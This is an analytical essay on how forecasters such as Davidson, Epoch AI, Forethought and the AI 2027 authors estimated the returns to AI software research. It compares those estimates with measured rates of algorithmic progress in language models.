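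Davidson also tried to estimate r from Yudkowsky's evidence on human evolution. Yudkowsky held that brains had grown fourfold from *Australopithecus* to modern humans without improvements becoming much harder to find. If the brain's "software" also improved fourfold, and the difficulty of improving it less than doubled, then 4^(1/r) is less than 2 and r is greater than 2. Davidson gave this estimate little weight because natural selection for intelligence may have strengthened as accumulating culture made learning from others more valuable.

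Davidson's r relates progress to research effort but leaves out computing power, which Yudkowsky had also wanted in such a model. In the full simulation, software research depends partly on computing power for experiments, but the data behind the 2.5 figure do not separate the contribution of computing power from that of the researchers.

### What the halving changes

If research grows at 25 percent a year, an r of 2.5 means efficiency grows at 62 percent a year instead of 31, with a halving time of 13 months instead of 27. Davidson estimated that this would bring AGI forward by about three years and make takeoff faster.

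The consequences are larger once AI contributes to the research. In a simplified version of the model, once AI has automated about a quarter of the tasks, it adds more to the growth of research input than human hiring does. From then on, r determines how strongly each improvement in AI contributes to the next. Davidson's model thus uses Cotra's judgment about a slow background trend to set the strength of a feedback loop that she did not have in mind when she made that judgment.

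Davidson ran 10,000 simulations, drawing r from between 0.8 and 5, with half the probability below his best guess of 1.25 and half above it. Within each half, he spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. Under this distribution, r starts below 1 in a quarter of the draws. If he had kept 2.5 as his best guess, with the same range, the share would have been a tenth.

The value of r falls as algorithms improve. Davidson assumed that it falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude of progress, reaching zero at a physical limit. An r that starts at 1.25 drops below 1 after a fifth of the distance to that limit, and one that starts at 2.5 does so after three fifths. If the limit were ten orders of magnitude away, acceleration on fixed hardware would be possible only during the first two orders of magnitude with a starting value of 1.25, and during the first six with 2.5. Researchers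 could easily make the first two orders of magnitude of progress before AGI arrives, so the halving of r's starting value may determine whether software-only acceleration is still possible by then.

Returns to software research had the fourth-largest effect on takeoff speed among the parameters Davidson tested. The computation needed to train AGI had the largest effect, followed by the gap between AGI and weaker AI, then the penalty for crowding.

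### A second estimate, and the use of classical problems

Davidson nevertheless put the probability of software-only acceleration at about 65 percent in an appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report*, where he re-estimated r without Cotra's adjustment.

He started with the computation needed to run an image classifier, which fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. Compared with 19 percent growth in the number of researchers, this gives an r of 2.9. He lowered r to 2.2 because work on this benchmark had probably grown faster than computer vision as a whole. He then lowered it to 1.7 because some of the gain may have been a one-off, as researchers had little reason to reduce computation before 2012. Finally, he guessed that r would fall by a third before AGI arrives, leaving 1.1. Because this is so close to the threshold, he estimated a probability of about 50 percent that efficiency gains alone would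 cause acceleration.

The calculation of 1.25 does not directly use classical problems, and a footnote there refers readers elsewhere for software trends outside AI. Classical problems affect the figure only indirectly, to the extent that Grace's survey influenced Cotra's choice of halving times. In the appendix, Davidson explicitly uses them to check the result from image recognition.

One check uses Sherry and Thompson's survey, in which the median algorithm family improved by 28 percent a year, or 25 percent compounded continuously, for problems with a billion items. Davidson found that spending on software had grown by 6 to 14 percent a year, assumed 10 percent growth in the number of researchers, and got an r of 2.5. He then deducted a third for the years before AGI, which gave 1.6.

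How well this check supports the image-recognition figure depends on the size of the problem. Davidson calculated that r would be 0.9 for a million items. For a thousand items, where the median algorithm family improved by 6 percent a year, the same method gives 0.4. He argued that AI systems resemble the largest problems because they have many parameters and training examples, but said he knew of no principled way to choose a size. Total spending on software is also only a rough measure of the research that went into these algorithms. He considered the check somewhat less informative than the image-recognition evidence because it covers algorithms in general.

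His other check uses Grace's finding that software accounted for about half of progress in many areas. He also assumed that software research had grown as fast as hardware research, which he called "extremely hacky". If outputs and inputs both grew at the same rates for software as for hardware, software must have the same r as hardware, about 7. The deductions he had made for image recognition would reduce this to about 2.5.

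This is the only place in the appendix where the half-to-equal ratio helps determine r, and Davidson used the top of Grace's range. At the bottom of the range, where algorithmic gains are half as large as hardware gains, the same method gives an r of 3.5 before deductions and 1.3 after them. The assumption about research growth matters just as much. If software research had grown at 20 percent a year, as it did in computer vision, while hardware research grew at 8.5 percent, equal gains would imply an r of about 3 before deductions.

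Grace's survey was one of several reasons Davidson raised his probability from 50 to 85 percent. Her records mostly show programs doing things their predecessors could not do at all, and he thought these gains mattered more than doing old tasks with less computation. He also cited an experiment with the board game Hex, in which programs trained with ten times as much computation needed only one-fifteenth as much during play to get the same result. If AI systems doing research found a way to train their successors with less computation, they could therefore use the computation they saved to make those successors smarter. Allowing for such gains, he guessed that r would start at around 3.

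Removing the classical evidence would leave the 50 percent figure largely intact, because image recognition alone supports it. The 85 percent figure would lose one of its supports, though Davidson did not say how much weight he gave it.

### Whether the gains depend on more hardware

Every record Davidson used comes from a period when computing power was growing exponentially, but software-only acceleration would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips. Hanson had considered this situation in 2013, when he suggested that better algorithms come from more computing power for experiments.

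Davidson accounted for the extra computation used in experiments. If classifiers would have improved half as much without it, the estimate of 2.9 falls to 1.45. But he doubted that the need for experiments would prevent acceleration at the outset, because more efficient AI also reduces the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so compute becomes a bottleneck only if each doubling needs more than twice as many experiments as the last. Because smarter systems might take more compute to test, however, he lowered r from 3 to 2 and the probability of acceleration from 85 to 70 percent.

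Christiano raised the related objection that new algorithms may be better mainly because they suit larger computers. If so, researchers who never got larger computers would soon run out of improvements, and a measured r would overstate what any number of them could achieve on fixed hardware.

Davidson replied that the image-recognition estimate already included a deduction for this, and that measurements at a fixed level of performance are less affected by the problem. He accepted more of the criticism of the classical evidence, lowering the estimate based on Sherry and Thompson's data from 1.6 to 1.2. He also lowered the estimate based on Grace's survey from 2.5 to 2, because the programs she studied had run on increasingly fast machines. His overall probability fell from 70 to 65 percent.

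He could also point to a direct test commissioned by Christiano and Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas had shaped much of Davidson's report. It compared Fritz, a 1998 chess program, with the 2021 version of Stockfish, at the amounts of computation typical of 1998 and of 2021. If Christiano is right, Stockfish's advantage should be larger at the 2021 amount.

Measured in rating points, the software gain from Fritz to Stockfish was smaller on modern hardware, at about 800 Elo compared with 1,000 on old hardware. But to match Fritz, Stockfish needed about 500 times less computation at the modern level and only 100 times less at the older one. Davidson called the result ambiguous. The computation comparison is the relevant one for his model, because r counts doublings of efficiency, not rating points. The software gain was 9 doublings on modern hardware and 6.6 on old hardware, so about a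 quarter of the modern gain depended on the newer hardware.

One pair of chess programs is weak evidence about AI research. But if a quarter of the doublings in machine learning also depended on growing hardware, the 1.25 in Davidson's main model would fall to about 0.9, below the threshold. His open questions include more experiments of this kind, which would run old and new algorithms on both old and new hardware.

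## Classical problems as evidence on returns to research in later models

Grace's survey had no record of research effort, so Davidson had to guess how fast research on classical problems had grown when he used them to estimate r. Three researchers at Epoch AI later looked for actual counts, among them Besiroglu, whose figures on machine learning researchers Davidson had already used. Their paper, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho 2024), estimates r for five kinds of software. Three are classical problems, namely chess engines, satisfiability solvers and linear programming. The other two are image recognition and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

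### Five estimates of r

The three researchers started from a standard equation in growth economics. If A is efficiency and I is the research done each year, then

g(A) = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

Here θ is a constant, λ is the crowding exponent from Davidson's model, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. The returns to research are r = λ/β. If λ is 1, the equation is equivalent to Davidson's.

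The quick way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research, as Davidson did. This works if both have grown at steady exponential rates for a long time. For chess, Erdil and colleagues had 255 data points, enough to fit λ and β separately. For each of the other problems they had only an average rate of progress, so they started with very broad assumptions about both parameters and updated them on that number.

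| Problem | Period | Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research | r by simple division | r, central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 55% | 23% | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 11% | 7% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 92% | 64% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 76% | 46% | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
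| Satisfiability | 1997–2018 | 35% | 8% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

(Outside chess, the research growth rates follow from the efficiency rates and the simple ratios. The chess interval follows from a standard error of 0.15.)

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the satisfiability interval lies entirely above 1. Epoch AI's summary for general readers, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, treats none of the results as statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with the satisfiability interval. It gives the most weight to chess, which has the best data and the lowest estimate.

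A field can have a high r even if it progresses slowly. Satisfiability solvers improved at less than half the rate of image classifiers, yet their r is more than twice as high, because the number of people publishing on satisfiability grew by only 8 percent a year. The researcher counts come from OpenAlex, a database of research papers, and depend on which papers one includes. For image recognition, Erdil and colleagues counted people who published papers tagged with both computer vision and deep learning. Deep learning was a small field in 2012, so this count grew by 64 percent a year, while Davidson had used 20 percent growth for computer vision as a whole. With his figure, the same efficiency data would give an r of 4.6.

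For image recognition and reinforcement learning, the central estimates nearly match the results of simple division. This is weak confirmation because the starting assumptions treated steady exponential growth as typical, which is when division works. One observation per field is not enough to test that assumption. Only chess has enough data to test it, and there division overstated r almost threefold.

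One advantage of the classical estimates, for chess, satisfiability and linear programming, is that they measure the computation needed to run a program. This is the relevant quantity for software-only acceleration, which depends on how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. The machine learning estimates come from the right field but measure other kinds of efficiency. The image recognition figure measures the computation needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure measures the amount of experience a program needs to learn from.

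### What the chess estimate measures

The developers of Stockfish publish the rating gain from each new version. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into computation saved, using the project's own figures for how much a faster computer raises the rating. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network on which developers try out proposed changes.

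The fitted values are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. Doubling the number of tests therefore makes progress about 31 percent faster, while each doubling of efficiency makes further progress about 28 percent slower. Simple division is inaccurate here because a young project improves quickly even if its research input stays constant, and division attributes all of that improvement to growth in the input.

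The result depends on how rating gains are converted into efficiency gains, which has been a problem for estimates of chess progress since Grace's survey. The conversion used here treats a doubling of speed as worth about 99 Elo points. If a doubling were worth fewer points, the same rating gains would represent more doublings of efficiency, and r would rise in proportion. It would reach 1 at about 82 points per doubling and about 1.4 at 60 points. All of Grace's sources gave values below 82, from 30 to 77. Those older figures describe other programs, so the Stockfish figure is the better choice for Stockfish. But an r of 0.83 is too uncertain to place chess below the threshold of 1, even before allowing for the standard error.

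The choice of input also limits what the estimate can show about AI researchers. Fishtest counts experiments, which take computing power, and does not count people, so 0.83 is closer to a return on experiments than to a return on developers' thinking. It does not show how much faster Stockfish would improve if a thousand more developers joined and testing capacity stayed the same.

The Stockfish data are at least strong enough to reject the hypothesis that testing, the measured input, has no effect on progress (p = 0.004). The same researchers could not reject the hypothesis that research had no effect on productivity in the whole US economy from 1948 to 2014 (p = 0.13), because research and productivity had risen together so steadily. Their central estimate of r for the economy was 0.25, far below any of the software estimates.

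### Satisfiability and linear programming

The high estimate for satisfiability rests on a ratio of algorithmic to hardware gains. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider concluded from their experiment with old and new solvers that algorithms contributed "at least as much" as hardware. Erdil and colleagues took Moore's law to mean a doubling every two years and inferred from this conclusion that solvers also doubled in efficiency every two years. This inference is the conversion rule T/q with a ratio of 1.

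"At least" suggests that solvers may have improved faster. But the solvers ran on a single processor core, so they needed less than a doubling every two years to match the hardware gain. Grace's measurements from solver competitions give slower rates. With research growing at 8 percent a year, her main result, a halving time of 3.3 years, would give an r of about 2.5 by simple division. The rates in her summary, 5 to 15 percent a year, would give 0.6 to 1.7. The one estimate clearly above 1 could therefore fall below 1 with other published data on the same problem.

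The estimate of r for linear programming depends more on the period than on the source. The estimate of 1.1 uses a ninefold speedup between 1998 and 2018. If research also grew at 7 percent a year between 1988 and 2004, simple division would give an r of about 7 for Bixby's 3,300-fold speedup. A forecaster using linear programming in 2004, just before progress stalled, would have found returns as high as those in chip making. Integer programming, the fastest-improving problem in Grace's survey, is not among the five.

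### Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4

Daniel Eth and Davidson used the new estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought on how likely software-only acceleration is. They list all five estimates but rely mainly on the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They consider the others less relevant because satisfiability solvers, linear programming and the chess engine do not typically use deep learning, and the reinforcement learning figure measures a different kind of efficiency. They also report that unpublished work at Epoch AI suggested an r at least as high for language models.

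Eth and Davidson also made their own estimate for algorithms in general. Like Davidson's earlier check, it starts from the 28 percent annual improvement that Sherry and Thompson found for the median algorithm family on very large problems. For research input, they looked at computer programming jobs in the United States, which grew about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and at computer science degrees, which grew 20- to 25-fold. Both imply growth of around 7 percent a year, so r is about 4. Davidson's earlier check had assumed 10 percent, which gave an r of 2.5. The result still depends heavily on problem size. For a thousand items, the newer method gives an r of about 0.9. Eth and Davidson advise taking their estimate with "an especially large grain of salt".

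Eth and Davidson then raised their estimates of r to account for two kinds of progress that efficiency measurements miss. They thought improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning AI systems or connecting them to tools, might increase r by up to a factor of two, and new abilities might increase it by another factor of two. Their best guess for r was then roughly 1 to 4.

Eth and Davidson gave no formula for combining the fields, but image recognition and the two increases are enough to produce the range. Starting from 1.4, one increase gives 2.8 and both give 5.6. The classical problems mainly make the range look less surprising. They also cite Grace's survey when they argue that an r this high would only make software comparable to hardware. They use her finding as a plausibility check, and no number in the calculation comes from it.

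They reduced the range to 0.5 to 2 because hardware would stay constant. They put the probability of software-only acceleration between 30 and 60 percent, assuming people did not act to slow it.

### A model built on image recognition

Later in 2025, Forethought published *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be*, which simulates how far such an acceleration might go. It sets r by making five adjustments to the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, without using any of the classical estimates.

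| Adjustment | Reason | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starting point | 1.4 |
| × 2 | More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Developers improve AI after the main training run | 4 |
| × 0.75 | Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | Researchers no longer get larger machines to adapt algorithms to | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | Returns fall before AI can take over the research | 1.2 |

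The simulation draws r from a distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, centred on 1.2, so r has about a 60 percent chance of starting above the threshold.

The final estimate is close to the starting point because large increases and large reductions nearly cancel out. All of these adjustments involve judgment. For example, the doubling for capability is a compromise between a factor of 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without the doubling, the median would be 0.6. With the doubling but without the two reductions for fixed hardware, it would be 2.8.

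The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how long image classifiers took to double in training efficiency. Epoch AI had found 9 months, whereas Hernandez and Brown had found 16 months in an older measurement. Hernandez and Brown held performance fixed, so their result should include fewer gains that appear only on larger machines. Their rate, which Cotra and Davidson had used as their main evidence, thus now serves as a correction. But the adjustment attributes the whole difference to hardware scale, although the two measurements also differ in method and period.

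Starting from a classical problem would have changed the forecast. Applying the same adjustments proportionally gives a median r of 0.7 for chess, 0.9 for linear programming and 3.0 for satisfiability. The first two values would make deceleration the expected outcome. The modellers instead chose a single machine learning benchmark, which is more relevant but leaves out the evidence of how much r varies between problems.

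### The AI 2027 forecast

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a rapid advance to superintelligence in the year after AI becomes better at coding than any human. The forecast behind it, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), uses no data from classical problems to set the rate of progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need for each stage with fixed hardware, then how much AI would speed up the work. For example, they thought people would probably need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and that the coder would make progress five times as fast. Simulations that let the speed rise during this stage gave a median of about four months.

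For later stages they used a relationship like Davidson's. They assumed that humanity would have done about ten years of research, at the pace of 2025, by the time AI could match the median researcher at a leading company. Five more years at that pace would bring AI to the level of a superhuman AI researcher, which would make progress about five times as fast. Going from 10 years of research to 15 is 0.58 doublings, and a fivefold gain is 2.3 doublings, so their inputs imply an r of about 4.

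That figure is very sensitive to the five-year guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave it an 80 percent interval of 1 to 25 years. With the other numbers fixed, one year would imply an r of 17, and 25 years would imply an r of 1.3. In a note added in December 2025, they wrote that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they considered unavoidable given how little evidence there is.

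They prefer a higher r than Davidson because they put more weight on new abilities. One can measure progress by how much less computation a new algorithm needs to match an old result, or by how much more an old algorithm would need to match a new one. They expect the second measure to show much larger gains, since old methods may never reach some results. In their chess example, Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, could study for billions of years and still lose to the best engines. The example supports the idea that no finite amount of effort can match some gains, but it gives no rate of progress, so it doesn't help anyone choose between an r of 2 and an r of 4.

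On 31 December 2025, they announced a revised timelines and takeoff model, the AI Futures Model.

### If progress depends on computation

All the estimates based on counts of researchers may attribute to people gains that came partly from extra computing power for experiments, a weakness Davidson had tried to correct for in 2023. Epoch AI cited this as a reason not to treat its estimates as strong evidence for software-only acceleration. It pointed to the similar historical rates of hardware and software progress, the coincidence that had puzzled Hanson in 2013.

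The equation in the Forethought model shows how large the error could be. Research input there combines labour, L, and computation for experiments, C:

research input = L^α × C^(1−α)

The exponent α is the share of the input's growth that comes from labour, if both grow equally fast. If AI supplies the labour and C stays fixed, the r that determines acceleration is λα/β. Dividing past efficiency growth by past growth in researchers gives something larger:

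measured r = (λα/β) × [1 + ((1−α)/α) × g(C)/g(L)]

If α is 0.5, the model's median, and computation grew as fast as the number of researchers, the measured r is twice the true one. The measured 1.4 for image recognition would then correspond to a true r of 0.7, or about 0.5 if computation had grown twice as fast as the number of researchers.

The model's reduction for this problem is much smaller, from 4 to 3. In the formula, this is equivalent to experimental computation growing only a third as fast as the number of researchers. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be* defends the smaller reduction by arguing that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so on this view the number of useful experiments researchers can run each year has grown slowly even though total computation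 has soared. The forecast depends more on whether this argument is right than on any difference among the five original estimates, excluding the one for satisfiability.

The equation also lets labour substitute for computation fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 in the Forethought model. If the elasticity is below 1, extra researchers become less and less useful when equipment is scarce. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 between research labour and research capital in the United States, using patent applications from 1968 to 2019.

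The Forethought model assumes that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast, which increases labour 900-fold. With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, research input then rises 30-fold, ignoring duplicated work. With an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8, it rises only about 4- to 8-fold, and no amount of additional labour could raise it more than about 5- to 16-fold. Acceleration would soon stop unless computation for experiments also increased. The estimate is only indirect evidence about AI research because it covers the whole US economy and measures patents, but it gives a reason to doubt that the elasticity is as high as 1.

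Ege Erdil, the five estimates' lead author, has himself argued with Matthew Barnett that r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data. If r did start above 1, they expected it to fall below 1 before software became ten times as efficient. In GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, investment drives software research, and better software does not feed directly into further research. GATE also limits total future gains in software efficiency to a factor of 10,000 by default, whereas Davidson's default limit was a trillion.

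Those who expect software-only acceleration reply, as Davidson did in 2023, that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Both inputs to research then grow with efficiency, and the condition for acceleration becomes λ/β > 1. At the Forethought model's median values, λ/β is 2.4. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that this reply may not hold if each generation of AI is larger and only experiments on large systems remain informative. The reply conflicts with the defence of the small reduction in r, because efficiency gains do not make more experiments possible if useful ones must always be nearly as large as the biggest training runs.

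Researchers might be able to learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, and Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could extrapolate the same way. This should work best for methods whose advantage stays constant with scale. It is less reliable for methods like the transformer, whose measured advantage over an older design quadrupled between small and somewhat larger runs, so a researcher who looked only at the small runs would have underestimated it.

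Kokotajlo and Lifland put more emphasis on choosing better experiments. They asked eight friends, all current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 for better choice of experiments. If people differ this much with the same computers, superhuman researchers might get much more out of them. But the answers are a very small group's guesses about a hypothetical company, and they cover only the range of human ability.

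Kokotajlo and Lifland also accounted for limited computing power when they estimated how much AI would speed up research. Six AI safety researchers told them how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60 percent of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more computing power. From that figure, they estimated that researchers thinking 30 times as fast, with no additional chips, would make progress only about 7 times as fast.

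Eth and Davidson suggested a historical test: investigate whether major advances such as the transformer became possible only because hardware was growing rapidly.

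## How the inherited rates compare with measured progress in language models

Cotra's halving times of 24 to 42 months mean algorithms become 1.2 to 1.4 times as efficient each year, and Davidson's forecast comes to nearly 1.4. Later writers usually give both as about 1.3. Neither rate comes from data on language models, which soon became the most capable AI systems. Several groups have since measured progress in language models, and most found a much faster rate.

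### The estimate of three times a year

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023. A language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a text, and its loss measures how poor the predictions are. Hernandez and Brown had retrained old image classifiers. The 2024 study instead took most of its loss figures from published papers and fitted an equation to them. The starting point was a scaling law:

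L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that no model could avoid. The other letters are constants. To represent algorithmic progress, the researchers let each parameter and each piece of text count for more as the years pass:

effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

effective data = D × e^(b × years)

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If algorithmic progress increases effective N at a continuous annual rate a and effective D at rate b, it multiplies effective compute by e^(a+b) each year. For example, if effective N and effective D each doubled every 17 months, effective compute would double every eight and a half months.

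The median halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold gain per year, which most writers round to 3. From 2020 to 2025, the inherited halving time of 30 months gives a fourfold gain, while a yearly tripling gives a 243-fold gain. A forecaster who used the inherited rate would have underestimated the gain by a factor of about 60.

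The equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date, which is false. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that relaxing this assumption could make the growth rate in one such model up to nine times lower. The equation also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same factor of computation for models of every size. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation, including some in which the exponents α and β could change. These fitted the data almost as well as the version they chose, so the data could not show whether the savings grow with scale, which later turned out to matter a great deal.

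### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so it is hard to track progress on a single test for long. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on one scale to compare models never tested on the same benchmark. They then estimated how much capability rises with computation within a family of similar models, and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. Their main estimate of software progress was sixfold a year, based on only twelve models from Meta's Llama families. Two alternative methods gave tenfold and twentyfold.

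Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold. The highest figures come from Aaron Scher, who analysed models from 2023 to 2025. The intervals below are at the 95 percent level, except in the last two rows, which use 80 percent.

| Estimate | Stage of training | Yearly multiple | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, with updated data | Pretraining | 3 | 1.5–64 |
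| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3 | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 2–50 |
| Epoch AI, reviewer's best guess | All training | 10 | 2–50 |
| Scher, after weighing other evidence | Mostly pretraining | 20 | 2–200 |

Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and reason through problems. Little public data exists on how much computation post-training uses, so the estimates capture this stage poorly.

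All five intervals lie above 1.3, which is good evidence that the inherited rate was too slow, but they help much less in choosing between 3 and 20. Epoch AI's reviewer found one implication of his own best guess, tenfold yearly progress, hard to believe. It would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two designs do not look that different.

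### Reaching a new capability and catching up with an old one

Scher measured what he called catch-up progress, which is how fast the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls after one developer first reaches it. Frontier progress is the reduction in the computation needed to reach a level nobody has reached before. Measuring it means estimating how much computation last year's algorithms would have needed to match this year's best model. Cotra needed the frontier rate, because the first transformative model will have no predecessor to copy.

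If every new algorithm saved the same factor at every scale, and developers learned nothing from each other's finished models, the two rates would be equal. But developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of a model called BERT and used 3 percent of the computation. Because distillation requires a finished model, it could make BERT's abilities easier to reproduce but could not have helped build the original.

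For each score level on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher fitted a line to the models that had reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model. The weighted average across levels was a 57-fold fall per year in the computation needed, which he rounded to 60, and the median was 16-fold. Estimates for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold.

A critic objected that two inefficient models were driving the result. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 were widely thought to have made up for weak algorithms with huge amounts of computation, so almost any later model would look like a breakthrough beside them. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the two models did not explain the high rates, but still thought the method overstated progress because developers tune newer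 models to the benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models do more of their work after training, which the measure doesn't count. Scher and the critic made similar forecasts for the following year, a 20-fold fall and a 13-fold fall respectively.

The median is safer to use than the average, which changed by almost a quarter when two models were dropped. Even the 16-fold figure applies only to copying, so a timeline model that used it for the frontier would predict dates that are too early.

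### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption that algorithmic savings are the same at every scale. They trained small models with older and newer components and measured how the savings changed as the models grew. At about 10^15 operations, all the innovations they tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. At 10^16, the reduction could be about 20-fold, which is less than the gain from hardware. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 operations, about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, gives a factor of more than 20,000.

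The large figure works out to an improvement of 2.23 times a year. The 20-fold saving on small models works out to only about 1.3 times a year over the same period, so a researcher who had measured only those models would have arrived at Cotra's rate.

Two changes produced most of the saving at large scale. The switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to the transformer accounts for 72 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from Chinchilla, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains how this could distort the 2024 study's estimate. If developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then invented nothing until 2025, but its advantage over LSTMs had grown tenfold as training runs got larger, the 2024 method would still give an estimate of nearly 40 percent progress a year.

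Cotra's forecast starts from the algorithms of 2020, which already included the transformer, so the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs does not count as progress from that base. If the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the compute saving on a log scale, all other advances account for a factor of about 16, out of more than 20,000. The historical rate of threefold a year may therefore be higher than the rate she should have used, even with perfect data about the past.

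The experiments are weak evidence for such a large correction. None used more than 10^18 operations, so the figure for 10^23 extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude. The experiments also excluded post-training, and the figure for the effect of better data came from other work.

Takeoff models depend on how much progress would remain if training runs stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent gains inflate r but expects the effect to be small. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. At 10^25 operations, the newer algorithms give a 2.5-fold gain. He guesses that AI companies measure progress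 every few months, which leaves little time for growing scale to distort the result.

Even in this example the growth rate of efficiency falls by about a quarter, and r falls with it. His defence also applies only to companies' internal measurements. The 2024 study covers eleven years, during which training runs grew by many orders of magnitude.

### Better training data

Some of the measured progress comes from better training text. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) collected a public recipe for building language models and a public body of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations. With 10^19 operations, the newer text made training 12 times as efficient and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient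 over six years, or a factor of 1.9 a year. The recipes alone contributed a factor of 1.24 a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar figure from a different case. In 2026, a model called nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about 1/600 of what GPT-2 had cost to train seven years earlier. The post attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 is again equivalent to 1.9 times a year.

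The same post estimates that core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the adoption of a well-tuned transformer. That is about 30 percent a year, the rate usually credited to Cotra. The author wrote quickly and claims no expertise, but the estimate is close to what Patel and Han measured for recipes. If algorithmic progress meant only better learning algorithms, the inherited rate would look about right.

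However, a timeline model cannot use such a narrow meaning, because it must count every change that lowers the computation required, including better data as well as better algorithms. Patel and Han also trained only small models. They suspect that careful text selection helps large models less, and that research on model design was valuable mainly because it made very large training runs possible, a benefit that measuring efficiency at small scale would miss.

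### The acceleration of 2026

Most of these measurements end by 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use such figures to compare models and agree on safety standards. Two days later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and where Cotra now works, published an analysis of the losses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss, or log-perplexity, had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

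This does not mean that algorithmic progress became seven times as fast, because loss also falls when developers use more computation. Converting the fall in loss into an efficiency gain requires knowing how much computation each model used.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the company solved its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then used computing power it already had. If the steeper trend lasted about eight months, spreading its gains over the two preceding years as well would give a fall of roughly 0.06 a year. That is still more than twice the earlier rate, so a backlog of two years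 would explain much of the jump but not all of it.

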